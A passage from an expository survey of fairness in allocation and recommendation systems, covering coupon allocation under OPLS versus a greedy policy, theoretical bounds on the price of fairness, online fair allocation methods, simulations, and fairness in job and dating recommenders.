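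But people care about more than equal chances. In *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, Babaioff and Grofman (2026) imagine dividing eleven identical goods between Alice and Bob. Tossing a coin for all eleven gives each of them 5.5 on average. Tossing a coin to decide who gets six and who gets five gives the same average, but most people would find it fairer, partly because Alice and Bob can both predict roughly what they will get.

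Full OPLS (β = 1) has the advantage that arrival order doesn't affect any of the three users' rewards. User 1 always gets 200, whereas under the greedy policy user 1 can get 80, 200 or 250 depending only on arrival order. The greedy policy also gives users a reason to let someone else go first.

A predictable allocation can still be unfair, since user 3 can predict getting the smallest discount every time. A common minimum standard for dividing goods among $n$ people is the proportional share, which gives each person at least $1/n$ of what the whole set is worth to them. In expected reward, user 3's proportional share is (60 + 100 + 70)/3 = 76.7. The greedy policy gives user 3 exactly this on average, and every weight above 0.2 gives less. Babaioff and Grofman also show that reducing variance can make outcomes less fair, even when everyone gets a proportional share on average. In one example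 with two people and two goods, the lottery with the lowest total variance sometimes gives both goods to the same person.

The problem gets worse if the allocation is repeated. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, warn about rules that give the better good to whoever feels more strongly about it. If the same two people keep coming back, the same one wins every time, and the advantage adds up. Over a hundred rounds at β = 1, user 3 would get a hundred 30% coupons, compared with about 33 of each kind under the greedy policy.

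Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, raise the same concern about organisations that use similar predictions. If several employers use the same hiring software, they can all reject the same applicants. In their simulations with at least three decision-makers, adding some randomness cut the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by more than 20%, while the average quality of those chosen fell by only 2%.

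The advantage at each end of the scale depends partly on how the example is set up. At β = 0, users have equal chances because they arrive in random order. If people with fast connections or more free time tend to arrive first, they get the 50% coupon more often.

Users also have equal chances only if they all rank the items alike. Suppose the expected rewards for items A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0 for user 1, 10, 0 and 9 for user 2, and 9, 10 and 0 for user 3. With random arrivals, the greedy policy gives user 3 item B in five of the six orders. User 1's reward averages 6.5 but would average 7.5 with user 3's recommendations. Freeman and colleagues note more generally that taking turns under every possible order does not guarantee freedom from envy in the long run.

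Under full OPLS, arrival order doesn't matter here only because the coupon with the largest relative reward gap is different for each of the three users. If a second person identical to user 2 came instead of user 3, and the averages stayed the same, whichever of the two came first would get 50% off and the other 30%. Arrival order also matters, at any weight, when there are more visitors than coupons, because the rule never reserves coupons and latecomers get nothing.

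### Whether the largest total is itself fair

One could argue that β = 1 is the fair end because a unit of reward adds the same to the total whether it comes from user 1 or user 3, and no one gets an item just because they came early.

This argument is strong when the expected reward is also the user's own benefit. For example, the numbers in the coupon example, divided by ten, could be percentage chances of being hired after one of three different job interviews. Going from β = 0 to β = 1 would raise user 1's chance from 17.7% to 20% and user 2's from 16.7% to 28%, but lower user 3's from 7.7% to 6%. The average chance would rise from 14% to 18%. Someone who didn't know which of the three users they would be might well choose β = 1, unless they cared mainly about avoiding the worst position.

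Maximum Nash welfare, a well-known fairness rule, also selects the allocation at β = 1 when benefits are measured in expected reward. The rule chooses the allocation with the largest product of everyone's benefits. Here that product is 200 × 280 × 60 = 3.36 million, and the next best allocation has 2 million. Because a product shrinks quickly when one person gets very little, the rule is a compromise between a high total and protection for the worst-off. Freeman and colleagues note that Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly, uses it.

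For coupons the argument is much weaker, because the total is the platform's money. All six allocations give out the same three discounts, so customers as a group do equally well under each. Maximizing the total gives the larger discounts to the customers who earn the platform the most, and user 3 receives nothing in return for always getting the smallest.

*On The Limited Cost of Consistency In Points-Based Rewards Programs* (2025) shows how large this kind of difference can be in loyalty schemes, where customers earn a free item after a certain number of purchases. The company can set one number for everyone or a different number for each type of customer. On average across 10,000 randomly generated cases, the worst-treated type got a free item 2.7 times as often under the uniform number as under the personalised ones. In these experiments the worst-treated were frequent customers, because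 the personalised scheme often made them buy 20 items first.

Even when the expected reward is the user's own benefit, some philosophers would object to β = 1. Jain and colleagues draw on John Broome, who argues that people can have a claim to a good, for instance because they need or deserve it. He recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims, so that someone with a slightly weaker claim still has a chance. If expected reward measured the strength of claims to the 50% coupon, users 1, 2 and 3 would have chances of 40%, 44% and 16%. Full OPLS gives them 0%, 100% and 0%, and the greedy policy gives each a third, so Broome's view supports neither end of the scale.

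Critics object that weighted lotteries sometimes pick someone with a much weaker claim. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other with a 1% chance. Following Brad Hooker's objection to Broome, they accept that it would be very unfair if the second patient won. As a compromise, they propose giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff.

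In a test on records of unemployed people in Switzerland, the aim was to help those likely to be out of work for at least a year. Holding a lottery for half of the places made the choices only 0.8% less accurate, partly because the predictions weren't very good to begin with. Only about 63% of the people with the highest predicted risk stayed unemployed that long.

### Allocations that no weight reaches

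The fairness weight covers only a small part of a platform's options. Max-min fairness, measured in expected reward, would give user 1 the 70% coupon, user 2 the 30% coupon and user 3 the 50% coupon. The lowest reward is then 100, compared with 60 at β = 1, and the total is 400. No weight produces this allocation reliably, and low weights do so only when the users arrive in the order 3, 1, 2.

Lotteries do better than the fairness weight at almost everything. The table compares some of them with weights of 0 and 1. In each lottery, the platform makes the draw before anyone arrives and keeps to it for that round of three coupons, so it must know in advance who is coming.

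| Rule | Total reward | Rewards of users 1, 2, 3 | Average discounts of users 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 540 | 200, 280, 60 | 70%, 50%, 30% |
| β = 0 in one round out of ten, β = 1 in the others | 528 | 198, 269, 62 | 68%, 50%, 32% |
| User 2 gets 50% off; users 1 and 3 toss a coin for 70% | 485 | 140, 280, 65 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| User 1 gets 70% off; users 2 and 3 toss a coin for 50% | 470 | 200, 190, 80 | 70%, 40%, 40% |
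| β = 0 | 420 | 177, 167, 77 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Using β = 0 in one round out of ten gives user 3 an average of 61.7, the same as β = 0.5 does, but raises total revenue from 483 to 528. For each of the other weights between 0.2 and 0.625, a similar mixture also earns the platform more revenue and leaves user 3 no worse off.

If users 2 and 3 toss a coin for the 50% coupon, every user brings in more reward on average than under the greedy policy. Nobody envies anyone before the toss if envy is measured by expected reward. So in this example, β = 0 gives every user less expected reward than they could have had, including the user it is supposed to protect.

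*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this kind of waste. The test adds up everyone's benefits one by one, from smallest to largest. An allocation is unfair if another allocation's running totals are never lower and at least one is higher, because the people at the bottom could have had more without any loss in the total. The coin toss between users 2 and 3 has running totals of 80, 270 and 470, all higher than the greedy policy's 76.7, 243.3 and 420.

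Their test also shows why equality alone is a poor guide. The greedy policy's most equal result comes when the users arrive in the order 3, 2, 1, with rewards of 100, 120 and 80. Added from the lowest reward up, these give running totals of 80, 180 and 300. The max-min allocation is less equal, but its running totals are higher, at 100, 200 and 400.

In terms of discounts, the coin toss between users 2 and 3 is unfair to both of them, because user 1 always gets the biggest discount. The coin toss between users 1 and 3 avoids this by giving all three users an average of 50% off, as the greedy policy does. The platform then loses 10% of its total reward instead of 22%.

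A platform that requires equal chances of every coupon cannot save money this way, because every such lottery earns 420 on average, the same as the greedy policy.

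## What theory says fairness can cost

In the coupon example, allocations that treat user 3 better cost the platform between 2% and 22% of its total reward, depending on the method. One invented example can't show whether such losses are typical. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, gave researchers a common way to measure them. If $S$ is the largest possible total and $F$ is the total under a fairness requirement, the *price of fairness* is

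$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

A price of fairness of 0.1 means that fairness reduces the total benefit by a tenth. The motivating case was US air traffic, where bad weather forces the authorities to reschedule flights. Researchers had worked out how to minimize the total cost of delays, but hardly anyone used their methods, apparently because some airlines would have ended up worse off.

### The largest possible loss

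Bertsimas and colleagues study two fairness requirements. The first, a version of max-min fairness, measures each person's result as a fraction of the most that person could get. It raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The second, proportional fairness, picks the allocation for which switching to any other would cause percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. When lotteries are allowed, proportional fairness is the same as the maximum Nash welfare rule from the previous section.

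Suppose that $n$ people share some resources and that each of them could get the same amount at best. Then the price of fairness is at most

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for max-min fairness and } \ 1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness.}$$

The max-min bound is tight, meaning that for every $n$ there is a case where the loss is exactly that large. The proportional bound is tight only when $n$ is a square number. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, closed this gap. With $k$ as the whole-number part of $\sqrt n$, their bound for three or more people is

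$$1-\frac{k-1}{n}-\frac1k \ \text{ if } n\le k(k+1), \qquad 1-\frac{k}{n}-\frac{1}{k+1} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

They also dropped the assumption that the most each person could get is the same for everyone. The price of either kind of fairness can then be arbitrarily close to $1-1/n$.

| Number of people | Max-min | Proportional, Bertsimas and colleagues | Proportional, Cao and colleagues | Either kind, when people's best possible results differ |
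|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 99.0% |

A small computer network shows where such large losses come from. Two cables lie end to end, and each can carry one unit of traffic. Ann needs only the first cable, Ben needs only the second, and Cat needs both. The network carries the most traffic, two units, if Ann and Ben each get a whole cable and Cat gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives each of them half a unit, for a total of 1.5, a loss of 25%. The total falls because each unit for Cat takes one from Ann and one from Ben. With 50 cables, 50 people who each need a different cable and 49 people who need all of them, max-min fairness cuts the total from 50 to 1.98.

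When people's best possible results differ, fairness can cause a large loss even with a single coupon. Suppose ten people want the coupon, and the platform would earn 100 by giving it to one of them and almost nothing by giving it to any of the others. Both kinds of fairness give everyone a one-in-ten chance, so the platform earns about 10 on average instead of 100.

### Why most losses are smaller

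These bounds are worst cases over a huge range of problems and use very little information about each one. They limit how large the loss can be but don't predict its size. With a million users, they are so close to 100% that they rule out almost nothing.

In the coupon example, users 1, 2 and 3 could bring in at most 250, 280 and 100. For three people with these maximums, the formulas of Cao and colleagues limit the loss to 41% under max-min fairness and 30% under proportional fairness. The actual losses are 11.5% and 0.7%. The max-min solution is a lottery over three allocations that gives every user 76% of their maximum, for a total of 478 instead of 540. The proportional solution matches full OPLS except that it swaps the coupons of users 2 and 3 in one round out of 36. Because it changes so little, it loses little reward, but it raises user 3's average reward only from 60 to 61.

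The bounds require lotteries or divisible resources. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker can give a whole resource to one of two people, who gets a benefit of 1, or split it, which gives each of them a tiny benefit $\varepsilon$. Splitting is the fair choice, but it loses $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total benefit, far more than the 11.1% bound for two people. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give each person an average benefit of 1/2 and lose nothing.

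The theorems also assume that the total is the sum of the same benefits that are to be shared fairly. They don't cover a coupon platform that tries to equalize discounts but measures its losses in revenue. The loss is still limited when there are as many coupons as users. If each of the $n$ users has an equal chance of every coupon, each gets their coupon from the best allocation with probability $1/n$, so the platform keeps on average at least $1/n$ of the best total revenue. In the coupon example, this guarantees 180, and the platform earns 420.

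### Independent tastes

The loss from fairness can shrink as the number of people grows if their tastes are unrelated. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, study how well the worst-off person can do in a market with $N$ people and $N$ goods, where each person's value for each good is an independent random draw from the same distribution.

Pick a value $\tau$ and link each person to every good that is worth at least $\tau$ to them. Everyone can get at least $\tau$ exactly when it is possible to pair all the people with different goods along these links. In a large random network this becomes possible once each link exists with a probability of about $\ln N/N$. Below that, some people probably have no links at all. The value that the worst-off person gets is therefore about

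$$F^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\ln N}{N}\right),$$

where $F^{-1}$ turns a percentile of the distribution into a value. With 100 people, even the worst-off person gets something that ranks in about the top 5% of the possible values.

Glazner and Leshem prove that the price of max-min fairness, the share of the best possible total value it gives up, goes to zero as the market grows if extremely high values are rare enough. How fast it falls depends on how the values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula implies a loss of at most about 4% with 100 people. If they follow an exponential distribution, where a few values are several times the average, the upper bound is about 41% with 100 people and still about 22% with a million.

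The theorem also requires independent tastes, so no good can be more popular than the others. Coupons don't fit this assumption, since all three users in the example are worth the most to the platform with the 50% coupon. The result is most relevant to items such as second-hand goods or jobs, where people want different things and a greedy policy already causes fewer conflicts.

### Fairness to items, and who pays for it

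Users also lose less from fairness to items and their sellers when their tastes are diverse. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, model a recommender that shows each user one item, chosen at random with probabilities the platform sets. They measure a user's result against that user's favourite item, and an item's result against what it would get if the platform showed it to everyone. The platform first makes the worst-off item's result as good as possible, then does the best it can for the worst-off user.

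Suppose there are two items, and each user gets a benefit of 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. If half the users prefer each item, the platform can be fair to the items while showing everyone their favourite. If everyone prefers the same item, fairness requires showing each item half the time, and every user loses 44% of their benefit. If a quarter of users prefer the less popular item, the worst-off users lose about 16%. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for any number of items and two types of user with opposite tastes, the loss to users from item fairness falls steadily as the mix of types approaches half and half.

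Items in their model never run out, but the pattern matches the coupon example with three 50% coupons in stock. Treating the coupons equally in that example costs 14% of revenue because all the users rank them in the same order.

Some users have to be shown the unpopular items, and Greenwood and colleagues prove that in the worst case these are the users the platform knows least about. The two-item example suggests why. Suppose three quarters of users prefer item 2, and someone new arrives. The platform estimates the newcomer's benefit as the average user's, which is 0.3 for item 1 and 0.7 for item 2. Showing the newcomer item 1 therefore appears to reduce their benefit by 0.4 and add 0.3 to that item's result. Showing item 1 to a known fan of item 2 would reduce that user's benefit by 0.8 and add only 0.1. The platform therefore sends newcomers to item 1 first, although three in four of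 them would much prefer item 2. Maximizing the benefit of the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the platform uses estimated benefits.

They also built a test recommender for new research preprints on arXiv. When it simply showed people the most relevant papers, over 47% of the papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to any user. As the theory predicts, requiring fairness to papers worsened recommendations more for groups of users with similar interests. Users with little data got much worse recommendations, but on average the fairness requirement didn't make this worse, although in theory it can.

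### Envy and leftovers when people arrive over time

So far the decision-maker has known who all the people are. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Fair Allocation*, worked with a food bank in New York State whose driver visits a series of sites without knowing how many people will be waiting at the later ones. If the truck carries $B$ units and the driver serves $N$ people, the fair share is $B/N$ each, but the driver learns $N$ only at the last stop.

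They measure unfairness as the largest difference between what anyone received and what they would have received if the driver had known $N$ from the start. Efficiency loss is the amount of food left on the truck at the end. Their main result is that if a policy holds this unfairness to $L$, its leftovers must be at least of the order of

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\ 1/L\},$$

where $T$ is the number of stops. Halving the permitted unfairness therefore doubles the unavoidable waste, up to the limit of $\sqrt T$.

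A rough calculation shows where $1/L$ comes from. The number of people at the last $m$ stops typically varies by about $\sqrt m$. The driver has to keep enough food for a high turnout, so a low turnout leaves about $\sqrt m$ extra shares. Giving people slightly more than planned can use up only about $mL$ of them. The remainder, $\sqrt m - mL$, is largest when $m = 1/(4L^2)$, where it equals $1/(4L)$. Giving all the leftovers to the people at the last stop would empty the truck, but they would get far more than everyone else.

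The theorem assumes that food can be divided into any amount, that a person's benefit is proportional to what they get, and that the number of people at each stop varies independently. The waste is unavoidable even if the driver knows how likely each turnout is, though it doesn't happen every time. The proof shows that it happens with a probability of at least about one in twelve.

Sinclair and colleagues also describe a policy that comes close to this limit. It sets a low amount that the truck can almost certainly give everyone, and a high amount that is $L$ larger. At each stop, the truck gives the high amount if the remaining food would still cover the low amount for everyone likely to come later. With 1,000 stops and $L = 0.1$, this leaves about 10 units of food unused, ignoring constants. Giving everyone a cautious fixed amount would leave about 100.

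We can infer little from this result about how much revenue a coupon platform would lose. Coupons can't be divided, and when there are more visitors than coupons, OPLS gives out every coupon. But the coupons may go to the wrong people, and the number left over doesn't measure that.

### Adding fairness to the objective

An allocation rule for arriving users can also pursue fairness directly. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2021), in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems*, extend their earlier method, which adjusts each item's price as its stock is used up. Instead of maximizing only the total reward, the platform maximizes

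$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) \;+\; r\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t(x_t)\right)$$

without exceeding its stock. Here $x_t$ is the decision at visit $t$, $f_t$ is the reward it earns and $b_t$ is the stock it uses. The function $r$ scores how fairly the platform has used its stock overall. For max-min fairness, it could be a weight multiplied by the smallest share that any item or seller received.

A fairness term lets the method's shadow prices fall below zero, and a negative price acts as a bonus for a resource that has received too little so far. Without the term, prices can't be negative, because using up stock never helps later users.

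To be fair to groups of users, the platform can add an imaginary resource for each group that tracks what the group has received. Suppose this resource counts percentage points of discount, and user 3's group has fallen behind. Each coupon's score for user 3 then includes a bonus for every point. If the real coupons' prices are the OPLS averages, user 3 switches from the 30% coupon to the 70% one once the bonus exceeds 1 unit of reward per point. The scores of users 1 and 2 don't change.

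The fairness weight β can't do this, because it only scales fixed averages and adds no fairness term to the objective. The rule keeps no record of who received what, so it can't adjust if the same people keep getting the smallest discount. Lowering β changes all users' scores at once, and any gain for user 3 is a side effect.

When visitors come independently from the same population, the method's total shortfall compared with perfect hindsight grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. This loss comes from not knowing who will arrive and is in addition to the price of fairness. If an adversary chooses the visitors, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best result.

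In a test on internet advertising, Balseiro and his co-authors gradually increased the weight on max-min fairness. Fairness improved substantially, while click-through rates, the share of advertisements that people click on, fell only slightly. This supports the idea that moderate fairness can be achieved with only a small loss in clicks, but the test concerned fairness between advertisers, not between the people who saw the advertisements. The method handles groups of users well only if there are far fewer groups than visits, so it can't treat every one-time visitor as a separate group.

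### Treating similar people alike

En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, adapt the same price-based method to be fair to individuals. They consider people who arrive in batches, such as the refugees who need to be placed in host communities each week. For each batch, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem that gives every person a lottery over places. The lotteries maximize the expected benefit minus the shadow prices of the places used, subject to

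$$\big|\text{expected benefit of } i - \text{expected benefit of } j\big| \le \frac{d(i,j)}{\gamma}$$

for every two people $i$ and $j$ in the batch. The distance $d(i,j)$ measures how different the two people are, and $\gamma$ sets how strict the rule is. Two identical people must have the same expected benefit.

For example, suppose there is one place in a city and one in a remote area. Amal would find work in the city with probability 0.9 and Bilal with probability 0.8, while each would have a 0.1 chance in the remote area. Sending Amal to the city gives the most expected jobs, 1.0 in total. If the distance between Amal and Bilal is 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, their chances of work can differ by at most 0.1. Amal then gets the city place with a probability of about 53%, which lowers the expected total by about 5%, to 0.95.

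En and colleagues prove that when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, the best fair allocation keeps at least a constant times $1/\gamma$ of the unrestricted total. This bound weakens only as the rule gets stricter, whereas the bounds of Bertsimas and his co-authors weaken as the number of people grows. The online algorithm adds a further shortfall of order $\sqrt T$ when the batch size is fixed.

In tests on survey data from refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, the algorithm came close to the highest total employment a fair allocation could have achieved with hindsight. In many realistic settings, the fairness rule reduced total employment only slightly. The earlier price-based method, which lacked the rule, treated a significant proportion of people unfairly by the same standard.

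The rule protects people only before the draw and only within a batch. One of two identical refugees can still end up in the city and the other in the remote area. If they arrive in different weeks, even their chances can differ. A coupon platform that serves users one at a time has batches of one, so the rule would have no effect unless the platform made users wait and allocated coupons to them together.

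### One round or many

The price of fairness also depends on the period over which it is measured. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a lender that chooses borrowers from two groups. People with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. Repayment earns the lender money and raises the borrower's score, while default loses the lender money and lowers the score. The fairness rule requires the groups' average scores after lending to differ by at most $\alpha$.

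In a single round, the price can get arbitrarily close to 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose 1% of group A are good risks, and a loan to anyone else in either group would lose the lender money and lower the borrower's score. All the lender's profit comes from that 1%, but lending to them raises group A's average. If that average is already as far above group B's as the limit allows, and the lender won't make loans that harm both itself and the borrower, it can't lend to anyone.

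The result changes over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang analyse lenders that invest in people whose scores would probably rise with a loan, even if these loans lose money at first. They prove that such policies cost lenders little and can eliminate the gap between the groups. Their tests on simulated data and FICO credit scores agree with the theory.

The loss from fairness is small only if loans change people's future prospects. A coupon could work the same way if it turned an occasional shopper into a regular one. The OPLS rule uses fixed expected rewards, so it cannot count such a gain, and a platform that judged a fairer allocation by one campaign's revenue would see the loss but not the later gain.

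## Simulations on synthetic and logged data

Simulations give more specific estimates than the theorems of how much reward is lost by making allocations fairer, but only for the data and behaviour that researchers put into them. Tanaka and colleagues ran one set on synthetic users and items and another on records from a video app. In both, they divided the total reward under OPLS by the total under the greedy policy. They didn't measure fairness or vary the fairness weight.

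### Two hundred invented users

For the synthetic data, they created 100 items and 200 users, each described by ten random numbers. The two parts of the expected reward, the probability of a click and its value, both mix personal and shared taste. For the value of a click, the formula is

$$q_r(x,a)=\lambda f_r(x,a)+(1-\lambda)\,g_r(x,a).$$

$f_r$ depends on the user's description, so different users have different favourites, while $g_r$ ranks the items the same for everyone. All users therefore rank the items alike at $\lambda=0$, as in the coupon example, and the rankings depend only on personal taste at $\lambda=1$.

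In the standard setting, λ was 0.5 and each item had at most 20 units. The researchers set the stock in three ways: at random, with more units of the items that earn most on average, or with fewer units of those items. They ran each simulation 100 times with new random data. In all but one of the tests, visits continued until every item had sold out. In all but one, both policies used the true expected rewards instead of estimates from logged data.

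| Change to the simulation | Effect on the advantage of OPLS over greedy |
|---|---|
| Tastes become more personal (higher λ) | Shrinks, but OPLS stays ahead |
| The most valuable items are the rarest | Grows |
| More users for the same 100 items | Grows |
| More stock of every item | Shrinks until the two are about equal |
| Larger random errors in the estimated rewards | Shrinks, but OPLS stays ahead |

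The first row fits the theory, since the greedy policy amounts to a lottery when users rank items alike. In the test of stock levels, the share of items with units left over rose from about 0% to 50% as the maximum stock per item rose from 5 to 30 units. This test used the version of OPLS that treats plentiful items greedily. It earned slightly less with the rough forecast of which items will sell out, but the pattern was the same.

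Letting visits continue until everything has sold favours OPLS, because there is then no penalty for waiting. In the demonstration with three users and five items, the greedy policy starts by giving item 5 to everyone and earns an average of 3.00 per visit, while OPLS's first choices earn 2.15. Tanaka and colleagues found that the greedy policy was ahead at first but OPLS finished with the higher total. A campaign could end before OPLS catches up.

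The demonstration also suggests a difference in fairness. By the end, the greedy policy had spread each item evenly across the three users, whereas OPLS had given most of item 5 to user 1. If the expected reward measured the user's own benefit, user 3, who starts with item 2 under OPLS, would get 1.72 from it but could have had 3.37 from item 5. The greedy policy gives users much less reason to envy each other, because they all end up with a similar mix of items.

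OPLS probably treats users least alike in the same conditions where it earns the most extra reward. This would be easy to test because the simulation already determines who gets each unit. The researchers would only need to change the weight in the rule and add up what each of the 200 users received.

The simulations also don't show how much reward OPLS misses, because they compare it only with the greedy policy. Since the true rewards are known, one could calculate the best possible total or test a rule with properly computed shadow prices. In the altered coupon example, OPLS beat the greedy policy but fell short of the best total.

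### Video records with invented stock

The second set of simulations uses KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Unlike an ordinary log, one part of KuaiRec records the responses of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so researchers can look up the outcome of almost any recommendation.

Tanaka and colleagues sampled 1,000 users and 1,000 videos and gave each video an invented stock level. Every recommendation used up one unit, since people on the app swipe through videos without clicking. The test therefore avoids the problem OPLS has when some users are more likely to buy than others.

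They then simulated an old policy that chose videos using very noisy estimates, and trained a small neural network on the resulting log to predict rewards. OPLS earned more than the greedy policy for every number of users they tried. This is the paper's most realistic test of learning from logs, because both policies used predicted rewards instead of the true ones.

In a separate test, they gave both policies the true rewards plus random errors. OPLS still outperformed the greedy policy, and a little noise increased its advantage, whereas noise had reduced it in the synthetic data. They suggest that OPLS may cope better with errors, but the results on the two datasets are not enough to establish this.

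Videos don't run out, so the stock limits are artificial. Tanaka and colleagues note that the limits could represent caps that keep popular videos from crowding out others, or rules that guarantee new videos an audience. Such caps protect videos and their makers, so the platform's total reward is again the only result relevant to users.

### Spreading applicants over vacancies

Researchers who build job recommenders were already measuring both fairness and accuracy in 2023. Their problem differs from the coupon problem because a platform reserves each coupon for the user who receives it, but can recommend a vacancy to hundreds of people when only one will be hired.

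*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt et al., 2023) illustrates this with four job seekers and four jobs. Jobs A and B are everyone's top two recommendations. If people apply only to those two, A and B get four applications each and C and D get none.

They used three measures of this congestion. Coverage, the share of jobs that the system recommends to at least one person, is 50% here. The Gini index of how often the system recommends each job is 0.5. The third measure, based on entropy, is −0.5. It runs from −1, when the system recommends all jobs equally often, to 0, when it recommends only one.

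Their method uses optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. A fixed total weight starts out split equally among job seekers and must end up split equally among vacancies. The penalty for linking a person to a vacancy is smaller when the predicted probability of a match is higher. When there are as many people as vacancies, the plan with the smallest total penalty gives each person one vacancy.

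Suppose one job seeker has a predicted match probability of 0.9 with job A and 0.8 with job B, and a second has 0.8 with A and 0.2 with B. Both match A best. The optimal plan has the largest product of odds, $p/(1-p)$, over the assigned matches. That product is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 if the first person gets A and 4 × 4 = 16 if the second does. The plan therefore gives A to the second person, since the first also matches B well. Swapping the coupons of users 1 and 2 in the coupon example works for the same reason.

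The method trains the recommender to predict applications while penalizing match scores that differ from the plan, rather than using the plan directly as the recommendations. An adjustable weight sets the size of the penalty, and a weight of zero gives an ordinary recommender.

Mashayekhi and colleagues tested the method on ten days of applications from VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders, and from the job site CareerBuilder. They trained it on the first six days, used the seventh to choose settings, and tested it on the last three. They measured accuracy by whether the vacancies people applied for in those three days appeared in their recommendations, and how high they ranked.

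With some settings, the method spread vacancies more evenly than the ordinary recommender with about the same accuracy, and occasionally better. It usually offered a better trade-off than two earlier methods that adjust a trained recommender's lists. One of these, FairRec, guarantees every vacancy a minimum number of recommendations. But an even spread of vacancies doesn't ensure that each job seeker has a fair chance, because some people may still face much stronger competitors.

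### Envy and inferiority

In 2023, Li, Kang and colleagues, in *FEIR*, proposed a measure of this disadvantage, which they call inferiority. It compares two people on the jobs that the system recommends to both:

$$\text{inferiority of } i \text{ to } h=\sum_{j \text{ recommended to both}} \max\{0,\; S_{hj}-S_{ij}\}.$$

$S_{ij}$ measures how suitable person $i$ is for job $j$. A person with high inferiority applies for jobs that the system has also recommended to a better-qualified rival. Li and colleagues use inferiority alongside envy.

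Their first example has two people and three jobs. Each cell gives how much the person wants the job, followed by how suitable they are for it:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Person 2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8 |

| Recommended to person 1 and person 2 | Total utility | Envy | Inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
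| A and B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A and A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C and B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues discuss the first three options and conclude that the best choice depends on the trade-off one wants. The fourth option is better than all three, because the two people have different favourites and the platform can recommend both. The fourth option also shows a weakness of the inferiority measure, which ignores applicants from outside the platform. Person 1 has a suitability of only 0.4 for job C, but their inferiority is zero because the system hasn't recommended C to anyone else.

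A conflict arises when people want the same job. In the second example, a single score stands for both desire and suitability. Person 1 scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three jobs, and person 2 scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Recommending the second job to both gives a total utility of 1.5 and no envy, but person 2 has an inferiority of 0.3. Recommending the third job to person 2 instead removes the inferiority, but total utility falls by 7%, to 1.4, and person 2 envies person 1 by 0.1.

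Their method takes the scores from any existing recommender and searches for recommendation probabilities that minimize a weighted sum of envy, inferiority and lost utility. On CareerBuilder data, with scores for 7,459 people and 11,020 jobs, they compared it with an earlier method that only evens out how often each job is recommended. The table shows the lowest unfairness each method reached while keeping more than 95% of the utility of ordinary recommendations. It gives unfairness as a percentage of the level under ordinary recommendations.

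| Jobs recommended to each person | Envy plus inferiority: Li and colleagues | Envy plus inferiority: earlier method | Inferiority alone: Li and colleagues | Inferiority alone: earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 64% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 32% | 8% | 14% |
| 50 | 28% | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 33% | 32% |

When each person received ten recommendations, the method removed 86% of the combined unfairness while reducing utility by less than 5%. The gain shrinks as the lists get longer, because it becomes harder to avoid recommending the same jobs to several people. On data from the Chinese job site Zhilian, the earlier method did better with lists of 50 when Li and colleagues trained their method on samples of users to save computing time.

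In one synthetic dataset, some users scored higher than others for all items. The method reduced the weaker group's inferiority from 4.25 to 1.15 and the stronger group's from 0.094 to 0.082, so the weaker group gained without making the stronger group face more competition. Item-side fairness also improved, as the Gini index of how often items were recommended fell by between 34% and 73% across six datasets.

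Li and colleagues argue that a job seeker is better off facing several similar rivals than one much stronger rival. In their example, the job seeker has a suitability of 0.7. The earlier method might recommend the job to one other person, with a suitability of 0.99, while their own method might recommend it to three others, with suitabilities of 0.69, 0.74 and 0.8. Whether the job seeker is better off with their method depends on how employers choose. If employers always hire the most suitable applicant, the job seeker loses in both cases. If the chance of being hired is proportional to suitability, it is 41% against the single rival and 24% against the three. The argument holds only if employers often overlook small differences in suitability but rarely large ones.

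Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, studied envy in online dating, where a match requires both people to show interest. The scarce good is the chance to appear near the top of other people's lists. Maximizing the expected number of matches gave popular users far more of it than others. A method based on the maximum Nash welfare rule reduced envy to almost zero and kept the number of matches competitive. They tested both methods on synthetic data and on records from a Japanese dating platform and a speed-dating experiment.

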